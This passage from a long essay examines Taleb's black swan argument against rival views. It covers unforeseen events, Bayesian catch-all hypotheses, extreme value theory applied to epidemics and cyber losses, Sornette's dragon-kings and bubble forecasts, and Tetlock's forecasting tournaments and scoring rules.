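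Even if we grant the premise, the argument rules out only a full description of an idea that nobody has had. Naming an invention is much easier than making it. Jacob Levy, another commenter on Holbo's post, points out that he knows what people mean by cold fusion, though nobody knows how to do it. So people can often predict what kind of thing will be invented, as some did with television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to build a set. They may also be able to predict its consequences, which depend more on what the invention does than on how it works. An economist can estimate how very cheap electricity would affect coal mines without knowing any nuclear physics.

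Timing is harder to predict because it depends on obstacles nobody has met yet, but some trends hold for a long time. According to dsquared, lifespans in rich countries have followed almost exactly the path actuaries projected when they planned US Social Security. The actuaries could not have described the medical discoveries to come, but they didn't need to, because the combined effect of many advances was steadier than the effect of any one.

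A correct prediction may be of little use when it is made. Holbo describes Albert Robida's novel *The Twentieth Century*, published in 1882 and set in 1952, which has round-the-clock news and something like podcasts. It also has Mormons ruling England and Russia lying under water after terrorists blew it up. A reader in 1882 had no obvious way to tell which of these to prepare for.

The wheel argument bears on forecasts of science and technology, AI included, but hardly at all on floods or tigers.

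### Unknown odds and incomplete lists

Long before Taleb, economists discussed dangers that could not be assigned odds. In 1921 Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they cannot. In a draft chapter, Taleb mocks Knight for this, suggesting that he perhaps never took risks, or perhaps lived near a casino, because computable risks hardly exist outside the laboratory. Taleb thus disputes Knight's idea of measurable risk but accepts his idea of uncertainty.

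For unlisted events, the more important distinction is between not knowing the probabilities of the possible outcomes and not knowing all the possible outcomes. Suppose an urn holds red, yellow and black balls in unknown proportions. Someone drawing a ball can't calculate the odds that it will be yellow, but knows it will be one of those three colours. *Decision-theoretic approaches to non-knowledge in economics* (2014) argues that work on Knightian uncertainty generally describes this situation, in which the probabilities are unknown but the list of possible states of the world is complete. If a wasp in the urn stings the person instead, that event was not on the list. A theory can represent such events only if it allows the list to be incomplete.

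This limits what mathematics can do about Knight's problem. *Probabilistic aspects of finance* (2013) argues that mathematics can analyze such uncertainty, and shows that some central arguments about hedging (offsetting one financial position with another) work without any probabilities. Those arguments therefore hold even when the odds are unknown. But the mathematics still has to begin with a set of paths that prices might take, and that set doesn't include events such as a trading partner refusing to pay.

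How fully anyone could complete a model's list of possible events depends on whether the limit lies in people's knowledge or in the world itself. In a 2010 abstract that MacTutor reprints, the economist Paul Davidson equates Taleb's uncertainty with Knight's and calls both epistemological, meaning that they come from gaps in what people know. He reads Keynes as treating uncertainty as ontological, a feature of the world. Keynes's examples in 1937 included the price of copper twenty years ahead, which depends on decisions that nobody has yet made, so there may be no fact for an expert to find. In the same journal issue, Andrea Terzi describes Taleb's world as one in which people should admit their ignorance and make their strategies more robust, on the assumption that objectively better strategies exist.

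Davidson says that the two views have different implications for policy. If we lack knowledge about the future, research can supply some of it, and somebody may already know the answer. If the future is not yet determined, research has less to find, and a government may do more good by making the future more stable, for instance by promising to support spending in a slump.

Taleb defines a black swan relative to an observer, which supports Davidson's reading. The wheel argument fits that reading less well, because nobody knew about wheels before the first one was invented. Taleb treats randomness and ignorance alike. This does no harm to someone who must decide immediately, but the difference matters to someone choosing between more research and a higher sea wall, because research can reduce only ignorance.

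### A reserve for "something else"

Bayesian statisticians treat probability as a degree of belief and revise it as evidence comes in. Their standard reply to the problem of unlisted events is that nobody should be certain of anything about the world. Dennis Lindley, a leading Bayesian who reviewed *The Black Swan* critically, called this Cromwell's rule, and *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) states it as never giving an empirical hypothesis a prior probability of 0 or 1. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability by a measure of how well the hypothesis predicted the evidence, so a prior of zero stays at zero, and no number of black swans could persuade someone who had ruled them out completely.

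*A few statistical principles for data science* (2021) recommends that modellers "spend" some probability on highly unusual events. If they know nothing about the colours of swans, they can start from the colours of birds in general. A seventeenth-century naturalist who had seen a crow could therefore have given black swans some probability. This advice is good when the surprise is a new value of a familiar variable, but it doesn't help when the model has no variable for the event, such as a roulette model that leaves out the possibility of a contractor using dynamite.

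Bayesians add a catch-all hypothesis for events that no model contains. *G.A. Barnard* (2017) reproduces a discussion from 1962 in which the statistician George Barnard objected that probabilities add up to one only if the list of hypotheses is complete, which it never is. L. J. Savage answered that one can always complete it by adding "something else", usually with a very small probability. Barnard then asked for the probability that a penny comes up heads, given "something else", and nobody could say. Lindley was content to set aside a probability of ε, of any size below one, for hypotheses that nobody had suggested. Barnard remarked that "choice of letter has an emotional significance", since mathematicians use ε for very small numbers.

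Barnard's question about the penny does more damage than his joke. Suppose a casino's model puts the chance of losing over $100 million in a year at 1 in 10,000, and the managers reserve 5 per cent for something outside the model. Then

P(loss) = 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × P(loss | something else)

If the last factor is close to zero, the answer is about 1 in 10,500. If it is close to one, the answer is about 1 in 20. The reserve is useful for showing that the model's own figure may hardly matter, but it leaves a range of more than five hundredfold. The expected cost is even vaguer because "something else" has no specified size. At $1 million per event, the reserve adds $50,000 a year to expected losses, and at $10 billion it adds $500 million. The managers also cannot tell from the 5 per cent whether to retire the tiger, guard the basement or look under the clerk's desk.

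A long calm also shrinks such a reserve. If "something else" means a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each day, and the two hypotheses otherwise predict the same things, Bayes' rule reduces the 5 per cent to 1.9 per cent after 1,000 quiet days and to 0.04 per cent after 5,000. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) discusses a prior that gives half its weight to the hypothesis that all ravens are black. After a hundred black ravens in a row, that hypothesis is about 99 per cent certain, leaving about 1 per cent for all the alternatives.

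Correct reasoning from an incomplete list of hypotheses can make someone almost certain of the wrong answer. *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) gives the example of a food inspector who thinks that each dish has a 1 per cent chance of containing *Salmonella* if the kitchen takes precautions and a 20 per cent chance if it doesn't. She tests five dishes and all are positive. That result is 3.2 million times as probable if the kitchen is careless, so unless she began with an extreme opinion, she should be almost sure that it is. Then it occurs to her that her test strips may be contaminated. Contaminated strips would give five positives every time, which makes the result 3,125 times as probable as it would be with clean strips and a careless kitchen.

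Wenmackers and Romeijn give the catch-all no definite probability. When somebody thinks of a new hypothesis, it takes its probability from the catch-all, and the probabilities of the old hypotheses keep the same ratios to one another. Piermont (2019), in *Unforeseen Evidence*, similarly extends Bayesian updating to evidence that a person had never considered. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's scheme loses the usual guarantee that beliefs will converge on the true hypothesis, though a modified scheme keeps a version of it. All these rules apply only after the inspector has thought of the strips, so they don't help her think of them.

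Andrew Gelman, also a Bayesian, thinks the probability that a model is true is close to meaningless, because the model is false in every area he has worked in. In his post *Dennis Lindley's and Christian Robert's reviews of The Black Swan*, he recommends checking whether a model misses important aspects of the data and changing it if it does. Dr John could have used this check to detect that the coin was loaded well before the ninety-ninth throw. But the check works only if the data already show some sign of the problem, and after a first explosion there may be nobody left to check the model.

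The economist John Quiggin, commenting on Holbo's post, says that he and Simon Grant have worked out conditions under which it is safe to ignore events that are not on the list. The listed events must be independent of everything else, and events elsewhere must not change how one ranks the listed outcomes. A casino that has just lost $100 million because of a tiger attack may fail the second condition, because a lucky gambler could now bankrupt it. Quiggin adds that only knowledge of the wider world can show whether the conditions hold. In *Monochrome swans* (John Q, 2014), he suggests avoiding poorly understood hazards, since nobody can put an upper limit on the loss in advance.

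A more practical idea is to sort unforeseen events by their consequences. *A Bayesian Variant of Shafer's Commonalities For Modelling Unforeseen Events* (2013) says that most decision analyses ignore such events, and proposes that an analyst raise the probability of each foreseen event to cover unforeseen ones with similar results. The casino's managers could not have listed the boxes of tax forms, but they could have listed a suspended licence, a cancelled show and a sudden need for cash, and raised the probability of each to allow for causes they had not thought of. The size of the increase would still be a guess, and the method fails where the consequences resemble nothing on the list. It does direct attention to exposure, which Taleb thinks people can often measure even when they cannot estimate the probabilities.

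### Whether the claim is true by definition

The claim that nobody can predict their own black swans is close to true by definition. Taleb's defenders can reply that the claim worth arguing about is that such events dominate outcomes. Bennett stresses that Taleb does not say black swans are common, only that they have more impact than we think. This claim could be false. If people were often surprised but the surprises changed little, black swans would be just as unpredictable, but Taleb would be wrong about their importance.

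The evidence that some events are missing from every model is thinner than the evidence about fat tails. Taleb's market data show that a few large price changes can dominate the rest, but every trader already considers price changes. For kinds of events that nobody had considered, he relies mostly on stories, which can exaggerate how unimaginable an event was. Before September 2001, people had discussed the possibility that hijackers might fly an airliner into a prominent building. Terrorists had seized an airliner in 1994, and it was widely believed that they planned to crash it into the Eiffel Tower. Americans had also considered before December 1941 that Japan might attack Pearl Harbor. In these cases, somebody had thought of this kind of event, and the failure was in giving it too little weight.

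A fairer test would start from lists of risks written beforehand. A researcher could collect the risks that several hundred companies named ten years ago and calculate what share of their largest losses since then came from causes that none of the companies had named. If Taleb is right about unlisted events, that share should be large. The researcher would have to decide in advance whether a broad entry such as "loss of key staff" covers a specific event such as a tiger attack on a performer.

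## The case that extremes can be estimated or give warning

An insurer with a century of flood records knows roughly how fast floods become rarer as they get higher. Some researchers think people can know more than *The Black Swan* suggests about events like these, which a model includes but whose worst cases nobody has seen. Statisticians who study extremes estimate how often an event beyond the record should occur. Didier Sornette, a physicist who works on financial crises, argues that some of the largest events have different causes from smaller ones and give warning.

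### The statisticians' objections

In 2007 *The American Statistician* printed Lund's review of the book with two other responses and a reply from Taleb, all of which MacTutor excerpts. Peter Westfall and Joseph Hilbe, writing as the journal's editors, recommended the book for its stimulating ideas, though not necessarily for its correctness. Their main complaint was that Taleb had made the error he illustrates with swans, by observing a few statisticians who preferred to avoid outliers and concluding that all statisticians did. They added that his sample was small and systematically biased.

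Aaron Brown, a friend of Taleb's, judged him "maybe 20 percent wrong" and told statisticians to attack the book's main ideas instead of defending themselves against its insults. Brown thought that little of the material was new to the profession. He found many errors, from basic mathematical oversights to "ignorance of entire subfields of statistics", and thought they led Taleb to overstate his case on matters central to statistical practice.

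Taleb answered that he criticises statistics only in a narrow but consequential set of circumstances, an argument that anticipated his four quadrants. He had spent his career working with derivatives, whose value often depends on the square or cube of another quantity, so a modest error in estimating extremes becomes a large error in valuation.

The answer is more moderate than a book that calls the bell curve a "Great Intellectual Fraud". If Taleb objects only to statistical claims about the size of extreme events, the dispute narrows to whether statisticians have a sound method for making them. They would point to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that estimates the frequency of events near or beyond the largest observed.

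### Fitting only the tail

When an analyst fits a single curve to a whole record, the thousands of ordinary values largely determine its shape, although they carry little information about the extremes. In extreme value theory, the analyst sets the ordinary values aside. The usual procedure is to choose a high threshold, keep only the observations above it, and note by how much each one exceeds it. For a large class of distributions, these excesses come closer and closer to a single family of curves as the threshold rises. It is called the generalized Pareto distribution:

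P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ controls how fat the tail is. When ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with tail index α = 1/ξ. As ξ approaches zero, the curve becomes an exponential, which has a thin tail. A negative ξ means the quantity has a maximum. To get the probability of a very large event, the analyst multiplies the probability from the formula by the share of observations above the threshold.

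This is a partial answer to Taleb's inverse problem. Many distributions fit the same record, but far enough out most of them have tails of the same form, so the analyst has two numbers to estimate and no need to know how the ordinary values behave. The difficulty is in estimating ξ. With σ = 1, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Shape ξ | Tail index α | Excess above 1 | Excess above 10 | Excess above 100 |
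|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none (thin tail) | 37% | 0.0045% | practically never |
| 0.25 | 4 | 41% | 0.7% | 1 in 457,000 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 44% | 2.8% | 1 in 2,601 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 9.1% | 1 in 101 |

For an excess of 10, a ξ of 0.5 gives a probability of (1 + 5)^(−2), or 2.8 per cent, and a ξ of 0.25 gives (1 + 2.5)^(−4), or 0.7 per cent. A modest error in ξ therefore changes the answer by a factor of four, and for an excess of 100 by a factor of 176. But most of the data lie around an excess of 1, where the two curves are almost the same, at 44 and 41 per cent.

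With k excesses, the standard error of ξ (its typical estimation error) is about (1 + ξ)/√k. An analyst would need about 140 excesses to distinguish a ξ of 0.5 from one of 0.25 at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If the threshold keeps the top 5 per cent of the record, the analyst needs 2,800 observations, or eleven years of daily prices or 2,800 years of annual flood levels. A lower threshold yields more excesses, but the formula may not hold there.

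Even a rough estimate can be useful. In Edge's *How Fat Are the Fat Tails?*, Taleb writes that alternative techniques do not give reliable measures of rare events either, except that people can tell when a remote event is underpriced. In the table, an insurer that assumes a thin tail puts the chance of an excess above 10 at 0.0045 per cent. The true figure is about 150 times higher if ξ is 0.25 and about 600 times higher if it is 0.5, so a buyer can know that the insurance is underpriced without knowing which value is right. A statistician might reasonably call that a measurement with a wide margin of error. On this point the two sides disagree less about the mathematics than about how wide the margin can be before the estimate is no longer useful.

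### Dykes and plagues

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, cite with approval Dutch engineers' use of extreme value theory to decide how high to build dams and dykes. After the flood of 1953, the Dutch government aimed to protect central Holland against a sea level with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000. No tide record is close to 10,000 years long, so the engineers had to extrapolate. Conditions were favourable because the same few physical causes (wind, tide and the shape of the North Sea) produce both ordinary and extreme storm surges, and every winter adds data.

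Cirillo and Taleb themselves applied the method to epidemics. They collected 72 that each killed more than 1,000 people, beginning with the plague of Athens in 429 BC. Half killed fewer than about 76,000, but the average toll is 4.9 million. The best threshold was about 200,000 deaths, which leaves 25 epidemics. They estimated ξ at 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52, so the tail index is about 0.6.

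A tail index below 1 implies an infinite average, which cannot be right for deaths, since no disease can kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb handle this by transforming each death toll before they fit the curve. If Y is the toll, L the smallest toll considered and H the world's population of 7.7 billion, they compute

Z = L − H · ln((H − Y)/(H − L))

The transformation barely changes the recorded tolls. For example, the Black Death's 137.5 million becomes 139 million. But a hypothetical toll of 7 billion becomes 18.5 billion, and the death of everyone becomes infinity. Because Z has no upper limit, they can fit an unlimited power law to it and then convert the result back into deaths, which gives a finite average. They call this average the shadow mean because it allows for disasters that could have happened but are not in the record.

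For epidemics above the threshold, they report a shadow mean of 20.1 million deaths, compared with a mean of 13.9 million in the record. Their own estimates imply a much larger gap. The formula gives 20.1 million only with a scale that they had reduced to make the curve describe all 72 epidemics. With the scale they fitted to the 25 large ones, it gives about 57 million. That figure is also sensitive to ξ, and becomes 14 million or 147 million if ξ moves down or up by one standard error while the scale stays fixed.

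The fatness of the tail is better established than the average. Old death tolls are often guesses, so Cirillo and Taleb altered each one at random by up to 20 per cent and repeated this 10,000 times. The estimate of ξ stayed above 1 every time, and the results were consistent when they deleted up to seven epidemics at random. These tests address errors in the chronicles rather than the shortage of large epidemics, and the standard error allows for a ξ below 1. But even at the bottom of the usual 95 per cent range, about 0.6, the variance would be infinite and a sample average would be unreliable.

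Taleb himself uses extreme value theory, but to learn the shape of a tail, not to forecast. In his technical book, he describes it as a study of the properties of tails. The pandemic paper gives no probability for a pandemic in the next decade. It concludes that policymakers should not compare deaths from contagious diseases with deaths from car accidents or falls from ladders, which have thin tails and cannot multiply.

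### Cyber losses

Insurers have to set a price, so they want more than the shape of the tail. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, tried to estimate how often an attack or software failure would do far more damage than any in recent years. An existing list held only 24 cyber catastrophes in thirty years, and six in the last decade, which is too few to fit a tail, so they looked for smaller events of the same kind. They used a language model to read insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and group those with a common cause. This produced more than 150 events with at least two victims each. Four of these were known catastrophes, including the faulty CrowdStrike software update of 2024.

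Insurance payments have deductibles and caps that hide the full loss, so the researchers measured each event by its number of victims. A power law with a tail index of 0.74 fitted well, which means that an event ten times as large is about 5.5 times as rare. They extrapolate that an event 100 times the size of the largest in the data should happen about once every 206 years and cost about $200 billion. They consider this loss bearable, since two natural disasters in the past twenty years have cost more. They also conclude that cyber risk is moving from black swan towards grey swan, because insurers can now say something about events they have not seen.

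Insurers can say something about extreme events, but not much about how often they happen. When Henderson and colleagues refitted the curve to 10,000 resampled versions of the data, the 206-year figure had a standard deviation of 621 years. A lognormal distribution, which would make the largest events rarer, fitted slightly better than the power law, but the difference was not significant. They kept the power law because they wanted a worst case.

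Their reassurance also depends on stopping at $200 billion. With a tail index below 1, larger events cost more per year on average than smaller ones, despite their rarity. Dividing the size of each loss by its estimated return period gives about $0.7 billion a year for a $20 billion event, $1 billion for a $200 billion event and $2.2 billion for a $2 trillion event. If the power law held that far, most of the expected cost would come from events larger than the one the researchers call bearable. Some natural limit must exist, as with pandemics, but the claims data do not show where it is.

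### When the process changes

All these extrapolations assume that the process that produced past events will also produce future ones. Sornette's main criticism of conventional risk management in *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) is that it calculates probabilities and expected losses as if the underlying rules stayed the same. The history of cyber losses supports this criticism. The fitted curve predicts an event ten times the size of the largest recent one about every 28 years, but the longer list contains nine such events between 1998 and 2026. Most of the losses on that list came before 2005, when computer worms spread widely. An insurer that fitted its curve to those years would have overestimated losses over the next two decades, and one that fits its curve to 2020–2024 may underestimate future ones.

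Epidemics raise the same problem over a longer period. The record includes plague before antibiotics and influenza before air travel. Cirillo and Taleb adjusted for one change, population growth, and found that their conclusions held. With that adjustment, the Antonine plague of the second century, which killed about 3.7 per cent of humanity, would kill 283 million people today. But nobody can adjust the death toll of a Roman epidemic for modern medicine with the same confidence.

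A record can also mix several processes, only one of which produces the worst events. In December 1999 a storm brought 120, 410 and 290 millimetres of rain to an airport on the Venezuelan coast on three successive days. The largest event recorded there since 1961 had been 140 millimetres. *Dragon-kings* (Sornette and Ouillon, 2012) reports that standard extreme value models could not account for the storm. The statisticians Süveges and Davison accounted for it by splitting the rainfall into three types. Two were single-day downpours with an upper limit, and the third was a long wet spell with a fat tail. But they built this model with the 1999 storm in their data, and a forecaster in 1998 would have had little reason to treat the long wet spells separately.

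### Dragon-kings

Sornette calls the Venezuelan storm a dragon-king, an extreme event that belongs to a different population from the smaller events around it because some mechanism that was not fully active in the others amplified it. Sornette (2009) explains the name in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*. A king may be far richer than the power law for his subjects' wealth would suggest, and a dragon is a different kind of animal. His simplest example is Paris, which is several times larger than one would expect from the sizes of other French cities. He attributes this to centuries of centralised government.

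*Prediction* (2010) presents dragon-kings as a "frontal refutal" of the black swan claim. If one power law covers all earthquakes, a great earthquake is a small one that kept growing, and nothing beforehand sets it apart. But if the largest events are dragon-kings, with a mechanism of their own, an observer might detect that mechanism beforehand. This is a good argument against treating every extreme as unpredictable, but it is weaker against Taleb's definition, since a crash that Sornette foresees is still a black swan for an investor unaware of his forecast.

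Sornette and Ouillon also raise a moral objection. They write that if catastrophes are pure surprises, "no one can be responsible", and they call this attitude dangerous. But a bank can be responsible for borrowing too much even when nobody could have known the date of the crash, and Taleb blames bankers on those grounds.

The best evidence for a separate mechanism comes from laboratories. When engineers put a composite material under constant stress, it emits small cracking sounds whose energies follow a power law, then breaks, releasing many times more energy than in any earlier crack. In an epilepsy experiment, Osorio and colleagues gave rats a drug that makes neurons excite one another more strongly. In nine rats on a low dose, the energies of the seizures followed a power law. Nineteen rats on the highest tolerable dose had many more very large seizures than the power law for the smaller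 ones would predict. Because the experimenters controlled the dose, they could show that stronger coupling had caused the very large seizures by making the neurons act together.

Nobody can run that experiment on a stock market, but Sornette believes something similar happens there. Rising prices attract buyers, who imitate one another and push prices higher, which attracts more buyers. Some trading strategies add to this by buying whatever has recently gone up. The market eventually becomes so unstable that almost any news can bring it down. He compares it to a ruler balanced upright on a finger. The ruler falls because of its position, and it hardly matters which puff of air tips it over. On this account, people who search for the news that caused the 1987 crash are overlooking its main cause, the instability that had already built up in the market.

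### Evidence from runs of losses

Sornette's statistical evidence depends on measuring the total loss over a run of falling days, instead of each day's loss separately. On the Nasdaq, an American share index, a one-day fall of 10 per cent happens about once in four years, or one trading day in 1,000. If the days were independent, three such falls in a row would have a probability of one in a billion and would happen about once in four million years. Yet losses as large as those three falls combined have happened many times in recent decades. Large losses evidently come in bursts, which an analyst who studies one day at a time will miss.

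Sornette therefore measures drawdowns, the total losses over runs of falling prices. He and Anders Johansen found that a single curve, with a tail slightly fatter than an exponential, described about 99 per cent of the Nasdaq's drawdowns. They rejected, at the 99.9 per cent confidence level, the hypothesis that the remaining few belonged to the same curve. Across the markets they studied, two-thirds of such outliers were crashes that followed large bubbles.

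An independent test by Janczura and Weron, which Sornette and Ouillon summarise, shows that whether a drawdown counts as an outlier depends on which drawdowns the curve is fitted to. Most of the largest 10 per cent of the Nasdaq's drawdowns from 1971 to 2000 were outliers when they fitted the curve to all the drawdowns, but they found none when they fitted it only to the large ones, as an extreme value statistician would. Hurricane Andrew and the attack on the World Trade Center likewise seemed to fit a power-law tail of insurance losses.

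Sornette and Ouillon reply that the two results together reveal two regimes, with a different mechanism behind the large drawdowns. That is possible, but a fat-tailed quantity with only one mechanism could give the same results. Extreme value theory does not assume that one simple curve fits both the ordinary values and the tail, which is why its users set the ordinary values aside. Bursts of losses can also occur without a bubble, since market turbulence persists, as Taleb's own data show. The drawdowns are therefore weak evidence for a separate class of crashes, though they are good evidence against treating days as independent.

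### A formula for bubbles

If bubbles do have their own mechanism, prices should show it while the bubble grows. Sornette's model for this is the log-periodic power law. *Diagnosis and Prediction of the 2015 Chinese Stock Market Bubble* (2019) describes it as growth that is faster than exponential, interrupted by short corrections. In its usual form, the logarithm of the price p at time t follows

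ln p(t) = A + B(T − t)^m + C(T − t)^m · cos(ω ln(T − t) − φ)

Here T is the critical time when the bubble should end. The second term, in which B is negative and m lies between 0 and 1, represents the feedback among buyers. It makes the growth rate rise without limit as T approaches, although the price stays finite. With m = 0.5, the growth rate doubles whenever the remaining time shrinks to a quarter. Such growth cannot continue, which is why the bubble should end at T.

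The cosine term adds oscillations that speed up. The time between each peak and T shrinks by a constant ratio, for instance from 16 months to 8, 4 and then 2, so in principle someone who sees the first few peaks can calculate T. The analyst adjusts all seven numbers, including T, until the curve matches the price so far.

The same mathematics has a less controversial use in engineering. Sornette reports that the European aerospace industry routinely uses it to predict when a rocket's pressure tank will fail, based on the cracking sounds the tank makes. Engineers can check such predictions by loading more tanks until they burst, whereas investors see only a few great bubbles in a lifetime, each in a somewhat different market.

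The formula's main weakness is its flexibility. *When Is Log-Periodic Power-Law Analysis Useful for Predicting Network Collapse?*, a study from November 2026, tested it on artificial data. When the data contained the accelerating oscillations, the formula estimated the critical time to within about 6 steps from as far as 400 steps away. But it also fitted smooth curves with no oscillations, including one that levelled off, with an R² between 0.996 and 1, where 1 is a perfect fit. A close fit therefore cannot show that a bubble exists, though if one does, the estimate of when it will end may be excellent.

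Real prices are noisier. *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions* (2010) classes the formula as "sloppy", meaning that very different settings fit the same data about equally well. Leaving out a few data points can change the conclusion about whether a bubble exists. The crash of 1987 is one of Sornette's leading examples, but *Financial LPPL Bubbles with Mean-Reverting Noise in the Frequency Domain* (2010) cites Feigenbaum's finding that the oscillations before it are not statistically significant without the last year of data. This weakens the crash's support for the formula, because an investor would have needed the signal before that year was over.

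### The record of warnings

Unlike most critics of black swan thinking, Sornette's group has published forecasts in advance. In June 2005 he and Wei-Xing Zhou posted a paper predicting that the American housing bubble would peak in mid-2006, which is about when it did. In June 2008 the group diagnosed a bubble in oil, and the price peaked on 3 July. *Bubble Diagnosis and Prediction of the 2005-2007 and 2008-2009 Chinese stock market* (2009) also lists British house prices in 2004 and two Chinese bubbles as successes.

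Two of these predictions look less precise on inspection. In October 2007 Sornette told a hedge-fund conference that a bubble in Chinese shares listed in Hong Kong would end in early 2008. By his account the index fell 20 per cent about a month later, which bore out his diagnosis of a bubble but came earlier than he had predicted. For the Shanghai index in 2009, the group gave 17 to 27 July as the most likely period for a crash. The index peaked on 4 August and then fell sharply. The group had given its window only a 60 per cent chance, so missing it by eight days does not discredit the forecast, but an investor who had bet on a crash in that period would have lost.

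Sornette stresses that he predicts the ends of bubbles rather than crashes, and that a bubble may end in a plateau or a slow decline. This caveat is honest, but it makes his forecasts easier to fulfil and less useful to anyone who wants to know how much they could lose. In 2025 he went further, arguing that prediction should mean diagnosing instability, as a doctor notices risk factors without naming the day a patient will fall ill. Doctors can check such diagnoses against thousands of patients, but a market warning with no date is much harder to score because nearly every boom ends eventually.

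The failures are harder to count. In 2002 Sornette and Zhou forecast that the American stock market would follow a downward log-periodic pattern, which they called an antibubble, and it did not. The economists Lux and Rosser cited this as evidence that the method fails. The group replied that extending an antibubble is a different task from dating the end of a bubble, and that the two should be scored separately. The distinction is fair, but it also removes a success from the record on bubbles, because an antibubble was the basis for a forecast Sornette often mentions. That forecast, made in January 1999, was that Japan's Nikkei index would rise 50 per cent that year, which it very nearly did.

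Independent work on Hong Kong's Hang Seng index also found false alarms. *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law mode* (2010) reports that some log-periodic patterns lead to a gentle decline or a further rise. It also describes two crash predictions published in advance, one right and one wrong.

Because crashes are rare, a method's false alarms can outnumber its correct warnings. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 yearly market records end in a crash, and that a method flags 80 per cent of those and only 10 per cent of the rest. It will give 16 correct warnings and 98 false ones, so about one warning in seven will be right. If its users published only the 16 correct warnings, readers could not tell how often it was wrong.

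Sornette's group designed a test to address this problem. In *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009) wrote down forecasts for four assets in November and December 2009 and published only a digital fingerprint of each document, a code that would expose any later change to the text. They revealed the forecasts on 3 May 2010. *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (2010), which describes a later round, states the hypothesis that forecasters can bracket the end of a bubble "with a reliability better than chance" and commits the group to reporting every case, right or wrong.

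This is the right kind of test, but four forecasts are too few. If each had an even chance of coming true by luck, all four would do so one time in sixteen. The sealed documents also cover only the assets the group chose to flag, so they cannot show how many crashes the method missed. To measure that, the group would have to seal a judgment on every market it watches, including those where it sees no bubble.

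## The case for better probability judgments of rare events

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, has collected and scored far more forecasts than Sornette's group. In 2005 he reported that political experts were badly calibrated, meaning that the probabilities they gave did not match how often the events happened. Taleb praised that work in *The Black Swan*. Tetlock then set out to find and train people who could do better. Taleb objects that even good probability judgments matter little when losses can be very large.

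### Tournaments and their scores

IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence services, sponsored four years of tournaments in which teams competed to give the best probabilities for questions about world affairs. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, explain that the organisers wanted questions that were neither hopeless nor trivial and would resolve soon enough to give the forecasters feedback. Experts therefore chose events they thought had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of happening. The topics included the possible fall of the Assad government in Syria in 2013, the gap between German and Spanish bond yields, and casualties in naval clashes in the South China Sea.

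The organisers scored each answer with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability f and the outcome o, where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (f − o)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecaster who says 75 per cent scores 0.0625 if the event happens and 0.5625 if it doesn't, while one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 every time. Tetlock's team looked for talented forecasters, trained them and combined their answers. The team called the best of them superforecasters. On more than 400 questions, the team's average scores were 25 to 70 per cent lower than those of its rivals, which included a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

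This is strong evidence of skill, but only for questions with probabilities in the middle range, because the Brier score barely penalizes mistakes about rare events. If the true probability is q, a forecast of f scores (f − q)² worse on average than a forecast of q. The penalty for saying 60 per cent when the truth is 50 per cent is therefore 0.01. The penalty for saying 1 in 100 when the truth is 1 in 1,000 is 0.000081, less than a hundredth as much, although the forecast is wrong by a factor of ten.

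Tetlock and colleagues suggest logarithmic scoring for rare events. If a forecaster gives an event probability f and it happens, the penalty is −log₂ f, which is 6.6 for a forecast of 1 per cent and 13.3 for a forecast of 1 in 10,000. The Brier penalties would barely differ, at 0.98 and 0.9998. But the difference in logarithmic scores appears only if the event happens. If each event had a 1 in 10,000 chance, an organiser would need about 30,000 separate questions to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one event happen.

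### Probability and payoff

In 2013 Taleb and Tetlock co-wrote a paper about binary forecasts, which give the probability of a stated event without accounting for its size. Tetlock and colleagues say the paper recognised Taleb's and Tetlock's research programmes as complementary. But Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, say it claimed the exact opposite, and that this was why Taleb refused to take part in the IARPA tournaments.

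Taleb set out his side at length in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2020). He describes a trader whose manager asks whether the market will go up. The trader says yes, and the manager is angry to discover that the trader has bet on a fall. The answer and the bet are consistent. If the market has an 80 per cent chance of gaining 1 per cent and a 20 per cent chance of losing 10 per cent, it will probably rise, but its expected change is a loss of 1.2 per cent.

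The same gap between probability and payoff appears in the tail. Let P(K) be the probability that a loss exceeds a threshold K, which is all that a binary forecast gives. Someone exposed to the loss needs G(K), the expected loss from all events above K. Each of those losses consists of K plus some excess. The first part contributes K times P(K). To add up the excess, we take each further unit of loss beyond K and weight it by the probability that the loss gets that far:

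G(K) = K · P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, with x running from K to infinity

For a power law, P(x) = C · x^(−α). If α is greater than 1, the integral equals K · P(K)/(α − 1), and therefore

G(K) = K · P(K) · α/(α − 1)

For distributions that follow a power law only at large sizes, the ratio approaches α/(α − 1) as K grows. Someone who estimates the expected loss as "threshold times probability" will be too low by this factor:

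| Tail | Expected loss divided by threshold × probability |
|---|---|
| Bell curve, at a threshold exceeded once in 10,000 | 1.06 |
| Power law, α = 3 | 1.5 |
| Power law, α = 2 | 2 |
| Power law, α = 1.15 | 7.7 |
| Power law, α = 1.1 | 11 |
| Power law, α = 1 or less | infinite |

The correction almost disappears far out in the tail of a bell curve, and Taleb suspects psychologists overlooked it for this reason. He uses the correction to challenge their finding that people overestimate the chances of rare dangers such as tornadoes and botulism. If a danger has an α of 1.15, a person who gives 7.7 times its true probability has the frequency wrong, but multiplying that answer by the threshold gives the correct expected harm. People may well mix severity into their answers, but Taleb has no direct evidence that they do. He also accepts that people overestimate small probabilities when experimenters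 show them the odds and a single fixed prize, where severity cannot explain the error.

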